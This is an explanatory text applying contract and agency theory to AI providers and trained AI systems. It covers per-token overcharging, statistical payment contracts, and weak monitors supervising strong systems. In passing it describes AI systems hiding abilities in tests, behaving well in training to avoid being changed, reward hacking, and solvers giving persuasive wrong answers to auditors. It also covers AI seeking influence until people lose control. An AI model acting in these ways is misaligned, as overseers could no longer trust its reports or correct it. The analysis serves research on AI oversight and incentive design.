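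A single run of the basic method accepts a wrong result with probability at most one third. If the running example allowed such a proof of success, the principal would have to pay 30 instead of 20 for an accepted proof, and she would keep 54. If she required ten independent runs, a failure would pass less than once in 59,000 attempts, and she would keep almost the full 64.

However, she can restore the prover to an earlier state only if she controls the computer he runs on. She cannot do this with a human freelancer or with an AI service that runs on its provider's machines. The guarantee also fails if the prover can store notes somewhere she does not reset.

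### Tasks that cannot be reduced

No such method works for every computation that relies on outside judgements. Suppose the principal asks whether any of a million records shows a violation. If one does, the agent can point to it. If he says none does, a single record could prove him wrong, and she would probably miss it unless she checked nearly all of them. Guan and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient check exists for such computations in general, even if the prover's computing power is limited. A debate would help only if the other debater had an honest interest in finding the record.

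Other tasks are not computations. A proof can establish that a program meets its written specification, but the customer may have asked for the wrong thing. Hammond and Adam-Day consider programming tasks that depend partly on unstated knowledge of the world, for which nobody can write a complete specification. A debate about such a program can narrow the disagreement to a small question, but someone must still be able to answer it. If the question is whether a treatment will keep a patient healthy for ten years, neither a debate nor a proof can answer it today.

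## Paying AI services for the quality of their output

Most people who use a large AI model have no control over the computer that runs it. They send a request to a provider and get back text or code, without seeing which model produced it or how much computing it took. Here the customer is the principal, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, treat the AI system and its provider as a single agent. They add that nobody designed the usual prices, a subscription or a fixed sum per token, to give that agent good incentives. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

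### What a price per token rewards

A provider who charges by the token can cheat in the same three ways as a car mechanic.

One way for a provider to cut its costs is to run a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) estimated in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* that the electricity for a million tokens costs $0.64 with the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 and $0.18 with the smallest. A provider who charges for the large model but runs the small one therefore saves $0.46 in electricity per million tokens. In their work on adaptive contracts, Saig and colleagues cite an investigation that found such swaps hard to detect from the answers alone.

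The provider can also sell computation that the customer doesn't need. Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill for this reasoning but hide it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that an accurate bill can still include unnecessary reasoning, and that a successful result does not prove the extra effort was worth buying. The paper cites a large comparison of AI agents in which more reasoning lowered accuracy in most runs.

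Finally, the provider can misreport the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

One defense is to make the provider publish the probability of each token, since a model would hardly ever produce some of these splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest believable split is then NP-hard, but a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. Their simple program splits a few tokens, checks once whether the result is believable, and reports the original tokens if it isn't. With a small Llama model on settings that allow unusual wording, the program inflated the bill by up to 11.2%, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost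 of the check. On stricter settings the gain fell to 1.8% or 0.28%. This was a simulation, and they did not investigate whether real providers overcharge this way.

The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. A provider could report any text as a string of single-character tokens, so if every way of splitting the text must cost the same, its price has to be the sum of the prices of its characters. A provider could keep its average profit margin, but it would lose money on some answers, particularly in languages that need more tokens per character.

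Charging per character removes the provider's incentive to miscount tokens, but the provider can still pad its answers or use a cheaper model. To reward quality, the customer has to pay for results. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) predicts that charging for consumption will remain the most practical option for now, because AI agents' token use varies so much that providers can hardly predict it. If customers paid for results instead, the provider would bear the risk of an agent using more tokens than expected.

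### Contracts as statistical tests

Suppose the customer pays a bonus if the work passes a test and nothing otherwise. High effort costs the provider c_H and passes with probability P_H. Low effort costs c_L and passes with probability P_L. As with the success payment in the running example, the smallest bonus that induces high effort is the difference in costs divided by the gap in probabilities:

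(c_H − c_L)/(P_H − P_L).

The customer can lower the bonus by choosing a test with a wider gap between the pass rates under high and low effort. Each result j that she accepts adds f_H(j) − f_L(j) to this gap, where f_H(j) and f_L(j) are the probabilities of j under high and low effort. She should therefore accept exactly the results that are more likely under high effort.

Statisticians know this rule as the most powerful test. A test can wrongly pass low effort, with probability P_L, or wrongly fail high effort, with probability 1 − P_H. These probabilities add up to 1 − (P_H − P_L), so the test with the lowest total has the widest gap between P_H and P_L and needs the smallest bonus. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that this is equivalent to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic theorem about such tests. A more elaborate contract can't reduce the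 largest payment needed, because if that payment is B, high effort can raise the expected payment by at most B times the widest possible gap.

This contract has the smallest possible maximum payment, which is useful to a customer with a fixed budget. It does not always have the smallest expected payment. In the earlier example with excellent, good and poor work, paying 20 for either good or excellent work costs 16 on average, but paying 40 for excellent work alone costs 12.

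Saig and colleagues considered customers such as a hospital that buys a program for sorting patients. The provider can secretly save money by training the program on less data. Suppose careful training costs 10 more and raises the program's accuracy from 70% to 80%, and the hospital tests it on past cases before paying.

| Test cases | Correct answers needed | Careful program passes | Careless program passes | Smallest bonus |
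|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 70% | 100 |
| 10 | 8 | 68% | 38% | 34 |
| 100 | 76 | 87% | 11% | 13 |

The hospital needs to know the right answer in every test case and roughly what accuracy to expect. If it demanded 90 correct answers out of 100, even the careful program would pass less than 1% of the time, so a bonus of 13 would motivate nobody. In calculations based on a standard set of handwritten digits, Saig and colleagues found that underestimating what extra data could achieve cost the customer little. But if the customer overestimated it even slightly, the provider did best by using as little data as possible.

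### When the provider's costs are unknown

These formulas use the provider's costs, which a customer rarely knows. In the 2024 paper, Saig and colleagues assume that she knows how often each model gets each score, but that all she knows about costs is an upper limit b on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. To be safe, she must assume that every other model costs as little as the cheapest.

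She then looks for the test that works best against whichever rival is hardest to distinguish from the best model. If R is the sum of the two error probabilities against that rival, the largest payment is b/(1 − R). If she wants to minimize the expected payment instead, the relevant quantity is the ratio ρ of the rival's pass rate to the best model's, and she expects to pay b/(1 − ρ). In the running example, shirking is the only rival and b is 10. R is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and ρ is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the bonus is 20 and the expected payment is 16, as before.

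Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts for three sizes of Llama 2 and of its programming version, CodeLlama, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The customer wanted the largest model. Two of the three benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, consist of programming problems, and unit tests (short programs that check the code) determined whether a solution passed. The third, MT-Bench, has 80 conversational prompts, and another language model, GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10. For MT-Bench, they considered contracts in which a higher score never lowers the payment.

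| Benchmark | Who or what judged success | What the customer minimized | Increase when she did not know the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3 unit tests per problem | Payment for a pass | 14.9% |
| HumanEval | About 8 unit tests per problem | Payment for a pass | 14.7% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | Expected payment | 15%, from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | Largest payment | 8%, from $6.16 to $6.63 per million tokens |

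(The paper prints the last increase as 1.7%, which does not match its own dollar figures.)

The increase is modest because the two smaller models cost almost the same to run. Switching to the middle model saves the provider $0.40 per million tokens, but a customer who didn't know the costs would have to allow for a saving of $0.46. This difference accounts for nearly all of the 15%.

However, the expected payment is $4.82, more than seven times the cost of the electricity for the largest model. It has to be this high because GPT-4's scores distinguish the models so poorly that a provider who used a smaller one could still collect about 90% of the payment. Similarly, the code contracts for MBPP cost more, even though it is the easier benchmark, because the models' pass rates on it are closer together.

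If the contract can pay less for a higher score than for a lower one, the expected payment falls to $0.92, but the largest payment rises to $73.40. At most one answer in 80 could earn that largest payment without raising the average above $0.92. The saving therefore depends on a few answers and might not recur with a new set of prompts.

### Choosing a model and a number of tokens

A provider can also skimp by giving a good model too little time to think. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent who chooses both a model and the number of tokens x to spend on each question. The customer sees only how many answers are right and pays a share α of their value. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

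q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k measures how fast it gets there. Each token costs c, in the same units as accuracy.

1. The agent adds tokens until the next one earns exactly what it costs, so αMk·e^(−kx) = c.
2. The resulting accuracy is M(1 − τ/α), where τ = c/(Mk). At a share of τ or less, the agent spends nothing.
3. The customer keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is highest at α = √τ.

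The best share has the same form as in Carroll's model, √(c/R), although the customer here knows everything except what the agent does.

An agent with two models to choose from switches to the better one only when the agent's share is large enough. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formula to two small Llama models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and assumed that the larger model cost four times as much per token. The fitted figures imply the results below.

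| Agent's share | Model used | Accuracy | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| 0.36 | Smaller | 47% | 30 |
| 0.37 | Larger | 70% | 45 |

A customer who raised the share gradually from 0.14 would see her profit fall and might give up just before the agent switched.

Sreenivas and Larson also let a learning algorithm play the agent, with pairs of Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma models. On MATH it generally switched models within 10% to 15% of the predicted share, with similar results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects. But they set the token prices themselves, usually so that a switch would occur, so the experiment tests whether an agent can learn the predicted behavior and provides little evidence about actual markets.

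Both benchmarks come with an answer key, and the basic model assumes that checking answers against it is free. A fixed cost of checking would not change the best share, but it would make the contract pointless if it exceeded what the customer keeps.

### Customers who can leave at any time

All these contracts cover a fixed amount of work, but people can usually cancel an AI service whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how this can stop ordinary success pay from working. It uses results from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software problems where a test suite checks whether the code works. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of them and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much to run.

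If the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment whichever model it runs. A success costs about 2.75 times as much to produce with Opus, so the provider uses Sonnet, however large the payment is. When the number of tasks is fixed, paying only if every task succeeds has the lowest expected cost. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, that condition is never met, so the provider earns nothing and again uses the cheaper model.

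Velasevic and colleagues keep a running likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two models fit the record so far. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28. When the customer leaves, she pays a fixed sum if the ratio is at most 1 and nothing otherwise. With these numbers, the provider needs at least five successes for every four failures to be paid.

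The fixed sum is again a difference in costs divided by a gap in pass probabilities, calculated for whichever way of leaving makes the sum largest. If the customer leaves after her first success, the sum must be about 9.5 times the cost of running Opus once. Other ways of leaving may require more. There are too many to check one by one, but an algorithm that works backward from the last possible task quickly finds the one that requires the largest sum.

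An honest provider bears a considerable risk under this contract. If the customer leaves after one task, a provider who used Opus goes unpaid 39% of the time. The customer can reduce this risk by raising the limit from 1 to 1/α. An honest provider then misses the payment with probability at most α, no matter when the customer leaves, but the payment has to be larger. The customer can also run a similar check knowing only the success rate the provider promised. However, she still needs the success rates and costs of both models to set the payment, and 50 tasks are a small sample for measuring a gap of 11 percentage points.

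A contract designed to deter one cheap model may not deter another, even if the second is less accurate and more expensive than the first. In the data for Claude models, however, a contract meant to secure Sonnet 4.5 and deter Sonnet 3.7 also deterred all the others on the leaderboard. Velasevic and colleagues also assume that the customer has enough bargaining power to propose such terms, but Artola Velasco and colleagues note that providers currently set the prices.

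### When the judge is wrong

Unit tests, answer keys and AI judges all make mistakes. Random mistakes make the models harder to tell apart by their scores, so the customer has to pay more, as with the noisy checks described earlier. A consistent bias is more serious, because these contracts use the score only as evidence of which model the provider ran. If a judge favors long, confident answers and the largest model writes them, the provider will run the largest model, as the contract was designed to ensure, even if its answers are no better.

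The provider may also find a cheaper way to get answers past the judge, such as telling the small model to sound confident. If the small model's answers then pass more often than the large model's, no bonus will make the provider run the large model, as with the faked test results described earlier. The mathematics of the test would still be correct, but only for the options the customer had considered.

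*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) combines payment for outcomes with liability for defects, which could discourage such tricks if the defects are discovered later. Someone would still have to establish that a defect existed.

Sreenivas and Larson leave "non-ground truth settings", where tasks have no answer key, to future research. In these settings, they write, "both the evaluation of correctness and the valuation of the task depend entirely" on who the principal is. One customer may want a cautious legal summary and another a bold one, so finding a better judge would not be enough. An agent that does not know which kind of customer it has would need to weigh the possibilities before it could decide how much effort to make.

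## Trained AI systems as agents

So far, the AI system has done the work and its provider has received the money. A developer who trains the system can influence it more directly with a reward, a number that scores what the system did. Training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The developer is now the principal, and the system is the agent.

Treating a trained AI system as an agent does not require assuming that it wants the reward. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behavior more likely. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) write that if a system's choices are consistent enough, economists can predict those choices by treating the system as if it had preferences, whatever happens inside it.

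### Rewards that cost nothing

In the running example, the principal keeps 64 instead of 70 because she has to pay the human agent 20 for a success. Giving a trained AI system a reward of 20 points costs her nothing. Suppose that she pays for the computing herself, that careful work uses 10 more of it, and that the system, like the human agent, skips this work unless the reward makes up for it.

| What the principal has to go on | She keeps, paying money | She keeps, giving free rewards |
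|---|---|---|
| A record of success that a court accepts | 64 | 70 |
| Her own judgement of success | 60 | 70 |
| A check that makes honest mistakes | 48 | 70 |
| A check that the agent can fake cheaply | 30 | 30 |
| No evidence | 30 | 30 |

When rewards cost the principal nothing, the principal has no reason to deny that the agent succeeded, so no court needs to know the outcome. A faulty check requires a larger reward, but a reward of 40 points costs the principal no more than one of 20. Free rewards don't help when faking success is so easy that the agent does better by faking than by working, however large the bonus.

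Rewards also have no upper limit in theory, so the principal could check one job in a thousand and give 20,000 points for each success she found. But a system learns from the rewards it actually receives, so it would learn very slowly from such rare ones. A reward can also depend only on what someone measures, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. The principal can get whatever she wants if she has exact measures of both the system's action and the situation, but rewards are useless if she has neither.

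The system also can't turn the contract down, so the principal doesn't have to compensate it for risk, and she can fine it as well as reward it. But she loses some information, because people who decline a contract reveal that they expect to do badly under it, as the slower installers did when they left Safelite.

The British government's AI Security Institute notes in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, that training changes the agent's preferences, which an ordinary contract does not do. A system that knows this may behave well during training to avoid being changed.

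### What the reward leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Contracts between people are usually, perhaps always, incomplete, but laws and customs fill the gaps. A courier paid by the parcel knows without being told that he shouldn't drive across gardens, whereas an AI system rewarded for each parcel delivered has only the reward to go on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can interpret its instructions in light of laws and customs, as people do.

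*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies multitask theory to the same gap. In the paper's model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the reward covers only some of them. The system's behavior depends partly on the reward and partly on the principal's true objective, which earlier training has instilled to some extent. Wang and Huang prove that aspects outside the reward never get more effort than the principal would like, and usually get less.

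Suppose a task has two equally important aspects, the quality of each rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward covers only one. If the reward and the true objective influence the system equally, it spends 80% of its effort on the rewarded aspect, and total quality is 5% below its maximum. If the reward has 90% of the influence, the system spends 99% of its effort on that aspect, and total quality is 23% below its maximum.

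Developers have an advantage over employers here. They often use another model to calculate rewards, and they can examine how strongly it responds to each aspect of quality. Wang and Huang propose comparing these weights with the principal's own to predict which aspects the system will overdo. For example, if the model gives longer answers higher scores, the answers will become too long. But Wang and Huang are wrong to state that a rewarded aspect gets too little effort if the reward gives it less weight than the principal does. In the two-aspect example with equal influence, cutting the reward's weight by a tenth still leaves that aspect with 78% of the effort, when it should get half.

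They also argue that the problem gets worse as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one aspect of quality, ten tools create 55 aspects and a hundred create 5,050. A developer who can check five aspects per tool covers 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred.

One could instead score the final result as a whole. A single score is enough if it measures what the principal values, as verified success does in the running example. Wang and Huang object that a single number carries too little information about so many aspects. Their paper contains no experiment, and its proof assumes that the reward covers some aspects and misses others entirely, so the proof doesn't apply to a score that measures what the principal values.

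### A bias the principal cannot see

Unlike the principal in Holmström's model, a developer may not know what her agent prefers. Bergemann and colleagues represent this with an example. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as a dose, with every number equally likely. The system knows the right number but prefers an action that is higher by b, its bias. The developer's loss is the square of the error.

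If she knows that the bias is 0.3, she can cancel it by deducting 0.6 points for each unit of the action. The system then chooses the right dose, even though she doesn't know what it is. But suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. The same deduction leaves the system 0.3 too low or 0.3 too high, with a loss of 0.09 either way. That is as much as she would lose by leaving a known bias of 0.3 uncorrected. Research into what a system has learned is therefore valuable even if it doesn't improve the system, because she can use it to choose the right correction.

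### Actions that nobody foresaw

Carroll proved that paying the agent a fixed share of output gives the principal the best guaranteed payoff when the agent might take unknown actions, as long as none of those actions can do serious harm. UK AISI doesn't assume that an AI system won't commit sabotage, and asks what arrangement would be best if the principal had to accept a less useful system to lower the risk of harm.

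Free rewards solve part of this problem. The principal can give the system a reward equal to the whole value of its output, with negative points for damage. In the running example, work earns the system 80 at a cost of 10. The system will choose an unknown action only if that action also yields at least 70 after costs, so the principal is guaranteed at least 70, compared with 33.4 under the best contract that pays the agent a share of the output. The harmful shortcut described earlier, which succeeds 55% of the time and otherwise loses 200, would earn the system −35 on average.

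This works only if the system has no strong preference of its own for causing the damage and someone measures the damage, because unmeasured damage doesn't reduce the reward. UK AISI therefore also asks which of an AI system's actions a contract can depend on.

The principal can also limit what the system can do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI choose which patients to treat, without knowing whether its objective is to help or harm them. She can fix the number of patients it treats and restrict the information it gets about them.

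Suppose a treatment helps 40% of patients (+1 each) and harms the rest (−1 each). Without the AI, the principal would treat nobody. With full information and a quota of 40%, a helpful AI would treat only the patients who benefit and gain 0.4 per patient in the group, but a hostile one would treat only patients it harmed and lose 0.4. Now suppose she limits the AI to information that may prove a treatment will help but never puts the chance of success below 20%. With a quota of 25%, she can gain at most 0.25 and lose at most 0.15. Fudenberg and Liang show that such lopsided restrictions are generally best, though she must know enough about the data to set the limits.

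### Whether agency theory can predict AI risk

Around 2020, economists and AI researchers argued about what agency theory implies for the dangers of AI. Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies, and some seek influence, until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that agents would earn enormous rents. He thought that anyone who expects AI to be radically different should have to explain why, since economists have studied agency problems thoroughly.

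Christiano replied that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. The harm comes later, from what the systems do with the influence they have accumulated. Agency theory can predict that an agent will earn 6 on a job, but not how he will use it. (A training reward cannot be saved or spent, so an AI system would need to earn something more durable, such as money or computing time.)

Skeptics also doubted that the existing models covered the right cases. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but the accidents that worry many researchers involve actions nobody expected. Economists could model a principal who lacks this knowledge, but the disaster would then follow almost directly from that assumption. The models' conclusions are sensitive to small details, and very few models have a principal who is less intelligent than the agent. Most also assume that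 a court can enforce the contract, which might not be possible against a very powerful AI.

Hanson answered that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. Others objected that people direct AI systems by shaping their goals, not by signing contracts with them, so courts hardly matter. This objection seems right for training rewards. Carroll's theorem shows that a model with unknown actions can produce a surprising result, but it leaves out the harmful actions the skeptics had in mind.

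*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers teams in which one language model assigns tasks to others. Each model receives text that the others do not, and experiments have found models pursuing goals that nobody assigned them. This is a good reason to expect agency problems in such teams, but a weaker reason to expect the usual remedies to work, since those depend on seeing results. In the paper's illustration, for example, an employer pays a miner according to how much gold he finds.

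### Using one AI system to control another

Bergemann and colleagues come closer to the case of a weak principal. In one of their results, the principal controls several systems by applying peer prediction to their reports of what they want, what they can do and what they believe about the others.

In their example, two systems each privately see a signal, high or low. Half the time both signals are high. Otherwise only one is, and each system is equally likely to see it. The principal wants both systems to act only if both signals are high, but each system always prefers to act. A system with a high signal believes the other's is high with probability 2/3, while a system with a low signal is certain that the other's is high. Each system reports its signal, and the principal scores the report as a forecast of the other system's report.

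| True signal | Average score if it reports "high" | Average score if it reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Low | 7/9 | 1 |

Honesty raises the score by 2/9 in both cases. The principal then adjusts the reward to cancel each system's preference for acting, and forbids any action other than the one she wants. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can obtain any behavior the systems are capable of, provided that systems with different characteristics also have different beliefs about the others.

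The proof relies heavily on rewards having no upper limit. If a lie is worth 10 to a system and two kinds of system differ by only one percentage point in what they expect of the others, the principal must multiply the scores by 50,000. She must also know what each kind of system would believe, and be able to see and prohibit actions. The general formula also uses the true state of the world, although the example does not need it. Honesty is an equilibrium but not necessarily the only one, so the result doesn't rule out collusion.

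Another result concerns a weak system that monitors a strong one. The strong system again chooses a dose with a bias of b. The monitor has a smaller bias and can observe b, but it cannot determine the right dose. When the monitor's bias is 0.1, the principal's average loss depends on how much power she gives the monitor.

| What the monitor may do | Loss if the strong system's bias is 0.3 | Loss if it has no bias |
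|---|---|---|
| Approve the system or impose a dose of 0.5 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the range of doses | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set any reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with full control over the reward replaces the strong system's bias with its own. This helps if the strong system is badly biased and otherwise does harm.

The principal can do better by giving the monitor a fixed list of rewards to choose from, one for each bias it might report. Each reward cancels the reported bias, but if the report is wrong, it also makes two doses far outside the normal range attractive to the strong system. For example, if one of these doses is 1.6 and the strong system's bias is 0.3, the monitor would like to report 0.2, because that would leave the doses 0.1 too high, as it prefers. But the strong system would then choose 1.6 whenever the right dose was above 0.9. The monitor's loss would be about 0.03,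 compared with 0.01 for a truthful report, so it reports the true bias and the principal loses nothing.

She only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias, but the monitor has to measure the strong system's bias exactly. If an honest monitor measured a bias of 0.3 as 0.25, the strong system would choose the extreme dose 5% of the time.

Monitors also need an incentive to check answers. Agarwal and colleagues study a solver that may give a persuasive but wrong answer and an auditor that decides whether to check it. Suppose the solver gains 1 from a misleading answer and loses 4 if caught. The auditor gains 3 for each error it catches, loses 1 for every audit and loses another 1 for each false alarm. In equilibrium, the auditor checks a quarter of the answers and half of the answers are honest. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the number of audits but makes the solver no more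 honest. Raising the auditor's gain for catching an error from 3 to 9 makes 80% of the answers honest.

Gradual training may never settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues kept changing the rewards. In their experiment, the solver and the auditor both used a language model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose an error. After each of 80 rounds of training, an algorithm chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well each had served the principal's objective so far.

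| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, simple right-or-wrong version | 60.8% |
| Fixed rewards, more detailed version | 59.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% under the simple fixed rewards. But it declined to answer far more often and solved fewer problems, so it scored worse on the principal's objective than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once. They also had reliable tests to establish which programs were correct, so the experiment examines how to use verified success and does not address how to replace it.

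### Agents that can be copied and tested

A developer can learn how an AI system responds to incentives much more easily than an employer can learn how a worker does, because the developer can run the same system thousands of times and change one condition at a time, while the employer sees one person do a job once.

A system may behave differently in a test than in use. Bergemann and colleagues assume that it can hide abilities but cannot fake ones it lacks. Suppose the principal uses test results to limit the dose a system can choose, and the right limit is 0.9 for a system with a bias of 0.1 and 0.7 for one with a bias of 0.3. If more capable systems are less biased, they get the higher limit and have no reason to hide their abilities, so the principal does as well as if she knew each system's bias. If more capable systems are more biased, they would do badly on purpose to get the higher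 limit. Testing is then worthless, and she should set the same limit for all systems.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) repeatedly tests whether language models shirk in teams, as Holmström's theory predicts. In the game, each model chooses an option without knowing which one is unsafe. Only a teammate can find out, by giving up a task worth 0.35 and paying a fee. In the simplest version, the teammate's behavior is fixed, and a model that investigates makes the team succeed, which is worth 1 in total. With a fee of 0.10, a model that maximizes only its own score should investigate if its share of the team's success is more than 0.45.

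Each model made 3,015 decisions at different fees and shares. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the theory predicts, with an average error of 0.013. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra were close, with average errors of 0.030 and 0.024. Anthropic's Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly, but it investigated in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own score. Some of its explanations mentioned protecting the teammate.

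Fable 5 still isn't a reliable teammate. In the full game, where the other model could also choose, Fable 5 investigated 56% of the time when investigating was free and 6% of the time when the fee was 0.15. A system's response to incentives in one test may therefore be a poor predictor of its response in another that looks similar.

Malenfant also used an automatic method to improve the models' instructions based on their scores. The team success rate of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of investigation fell from 51% to almost zero. The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. Its success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With its original instructions, the model succeeded 89% of the time when the pattern was removed and 100% when it was reversed.

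He proposes a remedy that would be impossible with human workers. The trainer replays the same situation with and without the investigation, varying which option is secretly unsafe, and rewards the model only if investigating improved the result every time. In an ordinary team, the principal has to infer each worker's marginal contribution from the joint result, but here she can measure it directly. With instructions developed this way, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 investigated, shared what they found and used it almost perfectly, even when the visible pattern changed. Smaller models still often failed to use the information. The method also requires the trainer to know which option is unsafe in every replay.
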